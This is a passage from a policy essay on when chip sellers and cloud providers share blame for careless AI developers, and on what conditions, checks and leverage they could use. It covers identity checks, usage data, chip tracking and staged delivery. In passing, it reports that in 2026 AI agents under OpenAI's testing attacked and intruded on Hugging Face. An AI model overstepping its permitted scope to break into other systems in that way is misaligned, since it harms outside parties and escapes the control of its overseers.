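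Sometimes these replies fail and a refusal would change nothing. Many people would still feel that the supplier shouldn't take part. Glover calls this view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a decent person may see lies rule the world but must not help them. He rejects it because refusing to take part can leave other people much worse off. In an example he discusses from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot 20 prisoners and offer to free 19 if a visitor shoots the other one. Glover thinks a visitor who refused on principle would care too much about his own virtue.

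Selling chips to a careless developer differs from Williams' example, since refusing doesn't obviously lead to any deaths and the supplier usually sells to make money. Christensen suggests that a seller who profits in this way exploits the victims, because the seller treats their danger as a business opportunity. He also argues that even an offer to sell can insult the victims by showing how little they matter to the seller. These insults can add up when several sellers make offers, although only one makes the sale.

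Both points are more convincing for deliberate abuse than for carelessness. They help explain why Microsoft was right to stop serving an Israeli surveillance unit that reportedly planned to move its recordings to another cloud. But most of the people a future AI accident would harm do not know they are at risk, let alone whose chips are involved.

Christensen also distinguishes exporters who sell only when they expect the sale to make no difference from those who sell either way. This suggests testing a supplier's sincerity by asking whether it would still sell if it learned that nobody else could. If it would, the existence of rivals is not its reason for selling.

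### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* set out what companies should do when their customers cause harm or might cause it. They are a standard of conduct, separate from legal liability. They apply to all companies, though they don't mention compute specifically. A model that could help someone start a pandemic threatens the right to life, so a supplier could reasonably include that risk in its human rights checks.

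| Company's involvement | A possible example with compute | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | A company releases its own model, which produces sexual images of real people | Stop or prevent it |
| Contributes to the harm | A cloud provider helps a customer run a system that it knows is dangerous | Stop contributing, and use leverage to reduce the remaining harm |
| Has only a direct link to it | A customer causes harm with chips whose seller had no part in the decision and no warning | Use leverage; if it lacks leverage, try to gain some; if that fails, consider leaving |

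The last two rows are hard to tell apart in practice, and suppliers have a reason to prefer the last. Lepora and Goodin hold that a supplier that knowingly helps has contributed, however remote it is from the decision. Under the Guiding Principles, the supplier could argue that it is only linked to the harm. That argument weakens once the supplier receives a specific warning and carries on as before.

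Leverage here means the ability to change the customer's wrongful conduct. A company that lacks it can try to gain it by offering incentives or practical help, or by working with others. Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the Principles, also asks what a company could have done earlier in the relationship, which is the main question for a chip seller.

Before ending the relationship, the company should consider whether doing so would harm people. If the relationship is crucial to its business, the company may need more time, but the more severe the harm, the sooner it should expect improvement. While it stays, it must be able to show what it is doing about the problem and accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences. Doing good elsewhere doesn't make up for a failure, so Nvidia's gift of computing time to British safety researchers wouldn't excuse it for supplying a developer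 it knew to be reckless.

### What arms exporters have to ask

States have already agreed on a test for dangerous exports in the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), which covers conventional weapons but not AI chips. The treaty took effect in December 2014 and has 118 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. The United States is not a party.

The treaty requires a government to refuse an export if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If that ban doesn't apply, the government must assess the risks and consider ways of reducing them, according to SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm. It must refuse if the remaining risk is "overriding". The legal commentary *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment* (2015) calls that word contentious. It could mean a risk that outweighs the benefits of the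 sale, or simply a substantial one.

The outright ban would be of little use for compute, since a government will almost never know in advance that a developer will cause a disaster. The second stage is more promising because Article 7 requires an objective and non-discriminatory assessment. A government applying it to chips would have to consider more than where a developer is headquartered. A careful developer in Singapore could then point to its outside testers and its power to stop a release, both of which current American chip rules ignore. The government would also have to consider safeguards before refusing.

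But the treaty mainly covers serious abuses that the arms could be used to commit or facilitate. A developer that releases a model without testing it may not be planning any abuse. A similar rule for chips would also need to cover recklessness, which governments would find harder to define than a war crime.

### What can the supplier say in its defence?

Huang's defence is that Nvidia's chips are general-purpose and that Nvidia doesn't run other people's companies. The first point is fairly strong. Christensen argues that weapons exist to affect other people, so anyone who arms an oppressive state should presume the sale will do harm. Most buyers of AI chips, by contrast, want to do something useful or at least harmless. An electricity company doesn't inspect its customers' safety committees, and a chip company can reasonably take the same approach by default. But selling a general-purpose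 product is less of an excuse once the supplier learns that a particular customer is using it dangerously.

Refusing to sell to a company is also different from running it, but the difference shrinks when a developer has only a handful of possible suppliers and would go out of business without them. A chip executive could then decide safety policy for an industry that never chose him. Musk's condition about harming humanity, for example, is so vague that applying it could depend on his personal judgement. This risk is a reason for suppliers to act only when the danger is serious and the evidence is good, and to follow the Guiding Principles' advice to consult independent experts in complicated cases.

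Cutting off a developer also hurts its users. A hospital may rely on the developer's model to sort scans, and its loss would be certain and immediate, while the danger from continued supply is only possible. A supplier might also argue that a flawed developer keeps a worse one from taking the lead. Christensen accepts a similar argument for some arms transfers, such as American supplies to the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, but considers such cases rare. A chip supplier would need evidence about both developers, and models of AI races lead to conflicting conclusions about which one to help.

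Suppliers are also uncertain how dangerous their customers are. That uncertainty is a fair excuse if they have looked and found little, but a poor one if they chose not to ask. A supplier that makes billions of dollars from one customer can afford to ask. A customer's refusal to answer is a reason for caution, though not proof of bad governance.

### A customer that ignores its own thresholds

Suppose a cloud company runs a developer's newest model. Two of the developer's employees send the cloud company test records showing that the model's ability to help people make biological weapons exceeds the limit in the developer's own safety framework. The framework requires extra safeguards before such a model is released, but managers released it without them. An outside tester confirms that the records are genuine.

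The developer didn't necessarily do wrong by breaking its own rule. The limit may have been too cautious, and managers may have had an honest reason to change it. If suppliers punished every breach, developers would also start publishing vague limits or none. So the cloud company should ask what the managers knew and why they went ahead, without revealing who sent the records. If they went ahead only to meet the launch date, they exposed the public to a risk their own company had called unacceptable.

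From then on, the cloud company meets all three of Lepora and Goodin's conditions. It voluntarily supplies computing power for the model, it knows its chips keep the model running, and it has good evidence that running the model this way is wrong. It does not share the developer's purpose, but the conditions don't require that.

How much a refusal would help depends on how likely another provider is to take over. Say the cloud company puts the chance of a disaster over the next year at 2 per cent, and the chance that another provider would quickly take over at 60 per cent. If nobody took over, the model would go offline and that risk would disappear. Refusing would lower the risk to 60 per cent of 2 per cent, which is 1.2 per cent. If the disaster would kill a million people, that reduction of 0.8 percentage points amounts to 8,000 fewer expected deaths. The estimates would be very rough,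 so a supplier should check whether its decision changes when it varies them.

The cloud company can get most of this benefit without closing the account. It could demand the missing safeguards within days and suspend only the new model if they don't arrive, so that customers of the older models keep their service. It could also lend the developer engineers or computing time to finish the work. The company has a good case for continuing if the developer installs the safeguards, but almost no defence if the developer refuses and the company keeps running the model for the money.

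The case is hardest when the developer threatens to move to a provider that asks no questions. The cloud company could then be right to stay, but only if it has good reason to think this will get the safeguards installed sooner. If it merely hopes so, it is using the inconsequence argument again. If it leaves, it should still warn the authorities, since its departure doesn't make the model safer.

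A chip seller with the same evidence would not be to blame for the chips it had already delivered if it had made reasonable checks before the sale and had no warning. It would share the blame for the next shipment if it sent the chips without asking about the developer's safeguards.

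## What conditions can a deal carry, and how are they checked?

A supplier that wants better governance from a developer has to write terms that somebody can check. Some terms cost the developer only a few documents, while others let outsiders examine its unreleased models or put its computing power at risk. The main options, roughly from the least intrusive to the most, are these:

| Condition | Who can check it | Evidence needed | Main cost |
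|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership checks | Chip seller or cloud provider | Company registers, owners' identity papers, source of funds | Staff time and delays for honest customers |
| Reporting of large training runs | Cloud provider; an inspector if the developer owns the chips | Billing and usage data | Low for rented chips, higher for owned ones |
| Security standards for model weights | Specialist auditors | Access logs and the results of trial break-ins | Engineers' time and slower research |
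| Published safety framework | Anyone can read it; only someone with inside access can see whether staff follow it | The document and records of release decisions | Little to publish, possibly a delayed product to follow |
| Outside evaluation before release | Independent testers | Access to the model, preferably also without its safeguards | Delay, and some risk of leaks |
| Incident reporting | A government agency or outside investigators | System logs, interviews, reports from victims | Searching records; legal and public embarrassment |
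| Staged delivery | Whoever certifies each stage | Results of the other checks | Empty data-centre halls and late revenue |
| Suspension | The supplier, ideally with an independent referee | Proof of a serious breach | Lost income for the supplier, lost service for users |

Suppliers can check a customer's identity and the size of its training runs largely from records they already hold. Somebody has to inspect the developer's internal operations to check anything about safety. Staged delivery and suspension help enforce the other conditions because they determine what the developer loses if it fails to meet them.

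### Checking who the customer is

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for the US government to make cloud providers run know-your-customer (KYC) identity checks like those banks run on their clients.

A provider would have to check any customer whose use of compute was approaching a set number of operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). Egan and Heim suggested initially setting this threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the leading models. Only a handful of models would have exceeded it. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a developer working at that scale could afford the paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly, since better algorithms achieve more with less compute.

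The customer would supply its incorporation papers, the names of its directors, and the identity of everyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. It would also explain broadly what it wants the compute for and name anyone it sublets to. The provider would check these details against government registers and watch for changes. It would report customers that match a high-risk profile, for example because they are on the Entity List, the source of their money is unclear, or they want far more compute than today's best models need.

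Most of this concerns who the developer is, but Egan and Heim added that if the government made safety commitments compulsory, providers could ask customers to confirm compliance before granting access. A developer's word is weak evidence of good governance, but asking for it has some value because a supplier can prove a false statement more easily than it can prove carelessness.

Without such checks, a provider can miss even a customer that makes little effort to hide. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, this became known only because Reuters journalists reviewed Chinese procurement documents. The November 2026 rule now gives chip sellers a strong reason to ask data centres how they check customers, but only to find restricted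 companies, not careless ones.

Banking also shows that a duty to check does little unless someone enforces it. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reports from other banks rose sharply. Some customers responded by splitting their payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. A developer could likewise spread its work over several cloud companies. The companies could catch this by comparing records, but competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Egan and Heim therefore asked the government for guidance.

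Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. A compute scheme should cost a tiny fraction of that, because cloud companies would have to screen perhaps a few dozen customers, while banks screen millions.

### Four jobs for a compute provider

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that providers could do much more than identify their customers, and described four roles providers could play.

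As a *securer*, the provider protects the developer's models from theft by guarding the building, keeping the hardware up to date and controlling the network. The developer remains responsible for its own accounts, software and staff. Heim and colleagues thought this combination, if done well, would stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. A supplier that worries about stolen weights therefore has to set standards for its own data centres as well as for the customer.

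As a *record keeper*, the provider logs who used which chips and for how long. After an accident, investigators can use these records to find out where a model came from. Providers already keep most of this data for billing.

As a *verifier*, the provider checks a customer's reports against the records. For example, a developer might claim to be training several small models when it is training one large one. Heim and colleagues suggested spot checks for less risky customers and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

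As an *enforcer*, the provider limits or ends access. It can stop one job, reduce the number of chips or charge a penalty, which would often be more proportionate than closing the account. It generally can't block a particular dangerous model, because it doesn't know which model is running unless it looks at the customer's code or data.

These roles assume that the provider and the developer are different companies. Google, Meta and xAI use data centres that they or their parent companies own, so they would be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover internal use too. An outside inspector would have to examine these developers' usage records, which would make even a simple training report more intrusive.

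### What billing and usage data reveal

A provider can often tell what type of work a customer is doing without reading any of its files. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks. The chips exchange data with each other in regular patterns but communicate little with the internet. A chatbot service exchanges data with its users all the time, and its load typically rises and falls with their activity. Providers commonly already collect the relevant measurements, such as power use and traffic between machines, to keep their systems working.

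In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, software trained to recognise these patterns distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that real data centres are more varied and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, and 10 of them are training runs that the customer should have reported. Software that misjudges one job in 20 would catch nine or ten of those runs but would also wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. The provider would therefore need to ask the customer for an explanation before reporting anything to a regulator.

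The *amount* of compute is easier to work out:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer achieves in practice. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 34 per cent utilisation, it does about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 38,000 chips for 90 days. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 on the same assumptions, but that doesn't fit the chip's published speed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26 operations as its threshold for reporting a training run to the government.

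A provider that works only from its bills can calculate an upper limit on the computing power a customer used for a single job, because the customer may have left some chips idle or divided them among smaller jobs. Measurements from the chips give a more accurate total.

None of this shows whether a model is safe. Like TPP, usage data don't show what a model has learned. They would look much the same whether the developer's managers read the test results or ignored them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking OpenAI's own tests at the time, so a provider watching only the chips would probably have seen heavy but legitimate use.

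Most providers have promised not to read their customers' code or data, so usage data are most useful for deciding when to check a developer more closely. A provider that sees a very large training run begin can ask which safety tests the developer has planned, and an outside evaluator can arrange to see the model when it is finished.

### Checking how a developer behaves

A standard for protecting model weights is probably the easiest conduct condition to write, because security auditing is an established profession. Auditors can check who has access to the weights, hire people to try to break in, and return later to see whether the developer has fixed the weaknesses they found. The United States already sets graded security requirements for cloud services that handle government data, and a supplier could adapt these. Good protection is expensive, though. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers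 to security and related work, which may be more engineers than a small developer employs in total.

A supplier can quickly confirm that a developer has published a safety framework, but finding out whether the framework affects decisions takes longer. The best evidence would be records from an actual release showing what the tests found, who saw the results, and who had the authority to block the release. A developer that can't produce any such records probably doesn't use its framework. If a developer has never delayed a release, it may have been lucky, or it may not be looking hard enough for problems.

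Evaluation by outsiders gives the supplier direct evidence about a model. Contracts would naturally require it before release, when the public is first exposed to the model. But the incidents of 2026 happened earlier, during internal tests, so a condition written in response to them would require an evaluation before a developer lets a highly capable model act on its own inside the company. That is more intrusive than an evaluation before release, because the developer has to show outsiders a model that it may still be changing and may never sell.

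Incident reports are the hardest to check, since nobody can easily count the incidents that a developer hides. A supplier can compare the reports with its own logs and with complaints from victims. Victims can disclose an incident before the developer knows it is responsible, as Hugging Face did when it disclosed an intrusion that OpenAI had not yet traced to its own agents. The supplier should also punish concealment much more heavily than the incident. If a developer loses chips every time it reports an incident, its staff will soon learn to describe incidents as routine faults.

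Employees are another source of information about violations. In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and bar employers from retaliating. It still needed to pass the House, and it covers only export violations. A supplier could write similar protection into a contract, so that an engineer who knows about a faked safety test can tell the supplier or an evaluator without losing her job.

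Embedded evaluators could check several of these conditions at once. They would work inside the developer for months, with access to its staff, logs and unreleased models, rather than receiving a finished model for a few weeks, as some testers do. They could see whether anyone responds to a warning. METR's access to Anthropic's records and staff after the 2026 incidents was a step towards embedded evaluation.

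Using an outside evaluator also helps when the supplier competes with its customer, because the evaluator could tell the supplier only whether the developer had met the contract's conditions. Amazon, for example, would learn that Anthropic had passed without learning how Anthropic's next model works. The main difficulty is keeping the evaluator independent. An evaluator who depends on the developer for access and fees has reasons to be lenient, so someone other than the developer should choose the evaluator, and the fee should not depend on the result.

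### Checks built into the chip

Technical measures in an AI chip or its software could give the seller some of the control that a cloud provider has.

*Location verification* estimates a chip's distance from signal travel time. A server in a known place sends a request to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic signature that identifies it. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply 10 milliseconds after sending the request, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. For a chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. The method can show that a chip is not in a forbidden country, but it can't show who is using it.

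Nvidia already has a tool for this kind of check. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already monitored more than 100,000 chips, fewer than half as many as Anthropic first rented from SpaceX in a single data centre. It collects readings from the customer's servers and sends them to Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the Blackwell generation and its successor, it can also confirm that the hardware is genuine and correctly configured. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses communication delays to help judge where the chips are.

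Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins or how auditors will confirm a location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has announced no penalty for customers that refuse. Nvidia also plans to keep sending staff to inspect chips after delivery. A sales executive at an American reseller with a base in Malaysia told Martin that the new export rules were slowing down properly vetted customers. He added that his company would gladly install the software if it helped them get approval.

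A *time-limited operating licence* would go much further. The chip would work, or work at full speed, only while it held a valid digital permission, which the issuer could decline to renew. A seller could then suspend a developer years after delivery, as a cloud provider can today. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

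The power to switch off chips remotely is dangerous. A technical fault or a stolen signing key could shut down a hospital's computers as well as a reckless developer's. Foreign governments would also hesitate to rely on hardware that the US government could disable. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, publicly made a similar objection, arguing that kill switches and hidden access would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. The objection has less force against location checks, which can't disable anything.

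*Attested records of use* are the measure most relevant to governance. Chips such as the H100 contain a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which can sign a statement about the work that runs inside it. A developer could use this to prove that it ran a particular safety test and what the score was, without showing anyone the model. In 2024 Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully proven such methods in commercial use. Nvidia's software now attests to the hardware and its configuration, but not to what a developer trained or tested. Even a perfect record would not show whether the test was a good one or whether managers acted on the result.

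### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether advanced chips sent abroad have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. It is one of the three chip bills set to be included in the annual defence act, which had not yet passed.

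The committee's version is milder than much of the debate suggests. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), it does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. It accepts some existing security practices and lets the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules. Commerce would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, hardware or regular on-site audits. Eastland reports that the bills changed little on their way into the defence package, and that Commerce would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the one-year deadline has survived, the requirement might not begin until late 2027. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached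 a forbidden user.

Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill should require random inspections instead of "periodic" ones. The objection is fair, since an expected inspection mainly tests how well the customer prepares for it. Commerce could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

The industry's main objection is technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could of course do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests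 for comment. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to make foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, but it does not prove that the software would work against a determined smuggler, which is harder than helping honest customers show where their chips are.

Nvidia also argued in October that known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. If so, tracking would put some burden on honest buyers and achieve little. Estimates of smuggling are too uncertain to rule this out, though Huang's December admission that smuggling occurs makes the argument harder to maintain. The cost of tracking doesn't look prohibitive. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts federal spending at $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Signals from the chip are the hardest of the permitted methods to evade, and Infobae reports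 that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, concluded in September that they would also be the cheapest.

For a supplier concerned about weak governance, the act would be useful mainly as groundwork for other conditions, because a seller can't hold a developer to them without knowing whether it still has the chips. A careless developer that kept every chip in its own data centre would still comply fully with the act.

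### Tying supply to safety standards

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, wanted the United States to limit the best American chips to buyers that agreed to minimum standards, as Egan and Heim relate. He suggested to the Financial Times that buyers should at least accept the voluntary commitments that leading American developers had just made to the White House. These included outside testing before release and protection for model weights.

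Suleyman's proposal is simple and would reach almost every large developer through a few suppliers. In principle, it would apply the same rule to companies in Shanghai and California, but American export law would not cover sales inside the United States, so Congress would need to pass a new law or Nvidia would have to impose the terms itself. Zhipu did not keep the promise it made in Seoul, so a signature is weak evidence that a buyer will comply. The plan would also need someone to check what buyers did after signing, and some penalty for those who did nothing.

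*International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes checking countries instead of companies. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify each jurisdiction whose regulators enforced them. Certified states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting AI chips to those jurisdictions, and the organisation could require both measures for certification.

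Under one proposal, international inspectors would audit national AI regulators, and each regulator would inspect its own country's developers. The idea comes partly from aviation, where an international body audits national aviation authorities and leaves each authority to inspect its own airlines. The inspectors would need to judge a few dozen regulators, not every developer, and companies could keep their secrets within their own country. A government would also have a commercial reason to regulate its developers, since all of them would lose access to chips and markets if it failed to do so.

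But certifying countries can repeat a fault of the current export rules. It would cut off careful developers in uncertified countries and let careless ones in certified countries keep their supply until their own regulators acted. The plan depends on national regulators that can examine developers and stop them. The United States is an unlikely founder because it has no federal licensing system for AI developers and might struggle to qualify. No certifying organisation existed in late 2026, and China would have little reason to accept the judgement of one it did not help to run.

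Later proposals have mostly been narrower. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule came closest to making supply depend on part of a developer's governance, because it set security standards for data centres. The Chip Security Act concerns where chips are. Foster's operating licences could in theory expire unless the developer passed a safety evaluation, though he has presented them as a measure against diversion. A plan like Suleyman's lacks evidence of whether buyers keep their promises, which embedded evaluators could provide.

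### An example: 100,000 chips in four stages

Suppose a developer with a capable model and no published safety framework orders 100,000 H200s for its own data centre abroad. The seller and the licensing agency agree that the chips will arrive in four shipments, three months apart. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the earlier formula gives the time that the chips delivered so far would take to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

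| Stage | Chips (running total) | Time for 10^26 operations | Test before delivery | Checker | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 (10,000) | 344 days | It has named its owners, purpose and other compute suppliers, and accepted the later tests | Seller and licensing agency | No delivery |
| 2 | 20,000 (30,000) | 115 days | The first chips are in place; trial intruders can't reach the weights; a published framework says who can stop a release | Security auditors and the agency | A 60-day pause to fix faults; unexplained missing chips end the deal |
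| 3 | 30,000 (60,000) | 57 days | Outsiders have tested its best model, and it has applied its own thresholds | Evaluators chosen by the agency | Delivery waits; after 60 days the seller may offer the chips to others |
| 4 | 40,000 (100,000) | 34 days | It has reported incidents and acted on warnings | Embedded evaluators | The seller cancels the stage; hiding a serious incident also ends technical support |

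At the third stage, evaluators could also run a drill. They would ask the person named in the framework to halt an internal test, and time how long the halt takes. If staff first have to find out whether that person is allowed to halt it, the developer has not put the framework into practice.

The deliveries get larger at each stage so that the seller still has a substantial share to withhold late in the deal. After the third delivery, the seller still holds 40 per cent of the order, compared with 25 per cent if all four deliveries were equal. By then, however, the developer has enough chips to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months, so withholding the rest would slow the developer down but not stop it.

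The gap between deliveries therefore matters as much as their size. If the developer began such a run when the second delivery arrived, the run would take 115 days. Evaluators would arrive before it finished if the gap were three months, but with a six-month gap they might find a much more capable model already in use. The contract should also require notice before any run of that size, including one on chips rented from another supplier.

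The contract has to specify who bears the cost of a delay. If each chip could earn $2 an hour, delaying the last 40,000 by a month would cost about $58 million. A seller that had to bear this loss would be tempted to overlook a failed test, though less so if it could quickly sell the chips to someone else, as it probably could during a shortage. Neither the seller nor a rival developer should decide whether the customer has passed, because both have a stake in the result.

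After the fourth delivery, the seller can only refuse new orders or withdraw support. If the developer rented the same 100,000 chips, the provider could keep testing the developer for as long as the contract lasted. It could also turn off part of the capacity if the developer failed a test. Heim and Egan write in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that rented compute can be "restricted or shut off at any stage". A supplier that expects to need this power should rent out the chips rather than sell them.

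## When do conditions change a developer's behaviour?

A condition changes a developer's behaviour if the developer expects to lose more by ignoring it than by meeting it. The developer must also believe that the supplier would carry out its threat. The arithmetic below illustrates these two requirements. Nobody has tested it on compute deals, and several of the figures are guesses.

### When is it worth complying?

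A developer complies when:

cost of complying < p × (V − A)

Here p is the chance that the supplier detects a breach and punishes it. V is what the supply is worth to the developer after the developer has paid for it, and A is what the developer's best alternative would be worth.

For example, Anthropic's lease of chips from SpaceX originally cost $1.25 billion a month, and either side could end it with 90 days' notice. Outsiders don't know V, but they can estimate it roughly from Anthropic's revenue and compute spending. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and had revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). At that ratio, $1.25 billion of compute supports about $2.6 billion of revenue. This example assumes that, after other costs, the leased chips are worth $750 million a month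 more than their rent.

Suppose also that Anthropic would need six months to fully replace the chips, and that makeshift capacity would be worth $250 million a month until then. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off overnight, Anthropic would lose $500 million a month for six months, or $3 billion. With 90 days' notice, it could do half of its search for replacements while the chips were still running, so it would lose $1.5 billion.

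Suppose SpaceX requires outside testing of every new model, which costs Anthropic $200 million in fees and delays. If SpaceX could cut it off overnight, Anthropic would comply as long as the chance of punishment was above about 7 per cent. With the notice period, the chance would have to be above 13 per cent. A short notice period makes it easy for a supplier to leave, but any notice reduces the developer's loss from being cut off.

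Anthropic's alternatives to SpaceX are poor in the short run but much better over several years. The $120.5 billion that it may spend with SpaceX equals only about 13 per cent of its total commitments, which IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* puts at $900.9 billion, citing an amended filing. Anthropic has also begun to lease chips directly and put them in data centres that others operate for it. But in its prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company calls the market for compute intensely competitive and says that many of its rivals there have far more money.

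### Would the supplier carry out the threat?

A threat to cut off supply is believable only if the supplier would lose less by carrying it out than by tolerating the breach. Anthropic would presumably keep paying during the 90-day notice period. If SpaceX found another tenant at the same price in that time, it would lose almost nothing. If the search took five months, the data centre would be empty for two of them and SpaceX would lose $2.5 billion in revenue.

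Some evidence suggests that other buyers are waiting. Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, reports that Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power. Musk says Google wants more, though he has an obvious reason to say so. SpaceX could also use the chips for Grok, but that may be worth much less than the rent. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays and mismatched chips.

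The cost of tolerating a breach is probably small for a private supplier, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose the breach creates a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $50 billion, an expected cost of $500 million. If SpaceX would bear a tenth of that through lawsuits and lost reputation, tolerating the breach costs it $50 million, little more than one day's rent. It would cut Anthropic off only if another tenant could move in almost immediately. A government that cares about the whole $500 million has a stronger reason to act, and it wouldn't lose the rent.

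SpaceX might still accept a loss to show other customers that it will enforce its conditions. This reason is weaker for a supplier with only two or three large customers.

The two companies have already begun to talk as if each could do without the other. In November 2026 an unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts suggested that Anthropic would leave in mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, Infobae reports. A week later he said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Anthropic has announced no such order. If Musk is right about the 10 gigawatts, SpaceX could withhold a large future supply, but it would have even more income to lose than it does now.

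### Why rented chips give longer-lasting leverage

A developer that rents compute needs its supplier every month, so V − A stays large as long as the developer has no good replacement. Once a seller has shipped its chips, it can withhold only servicing and future orders. Servicing matters for a large cluster because some parts are always failing, but a developer can often manage for a while with spare parts and its own engineers.

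A seller's leverage from future orders depends on how fast the developer is growing. A developer that doubles its computing power every year must buy as many chips next year as it owns today, so the seller can withhold a great deal. A developer that has stopped growing can wait to buy more until its chips wear out or become uncompetitive, which may take several years.

A rental contract can also limit a cloud provider's power to cut off a developer. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly cannot be cancelled except for serious breaches that go uncorrected, according to a Data Center Dynamics report relayed by Infobae. Amazon can therefore use its servers as leverage over Anthropic's safety practices only if the contract counts a safety failure as a serious breach. If it doesn't, Amazon is in much the same position as a seller that has already shipped its chips, except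 that Amazon still knows how much Anthropic is using its servers.

### Nuclear fuel in return for safeguards

Governments have traded dangerous technology for promises about its use since the 1950s. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, a country that wants American reactors or fuel must first sign an agreement with the United States promising to use them peacefully, protect the material and accept international inspections. It also generally needs American consent to reprocess the fuel, which separates plutonium that can be used in a bomb. In its 2009 agreement, the UAE went further and gave up reprocessing and uranium enrichment.

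A supplier can lose leverage once it has handed over the equipment, as Canada did with India. Canada supplied a research reactor in the 1950s in return for little more than a promise of peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation, but India still had the reactor. The United States later stopped supplying fuel for a power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai, because India would not accept inspections at all its nuclear sites. France took over the supply in 1982 and inspections continued at Tarapur itself, so India kept its fuel without accepting the wider condition.

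South Korea was easier to influence because it wanted more from its suppliers. In the mid-1970s it planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but cancelled the purchase after the United States held up financing for its next reactor and warned of damage to the wider relationship. However, South Korea also depended on American troops for its defence, so the reactor was only part of what it stood to lose.

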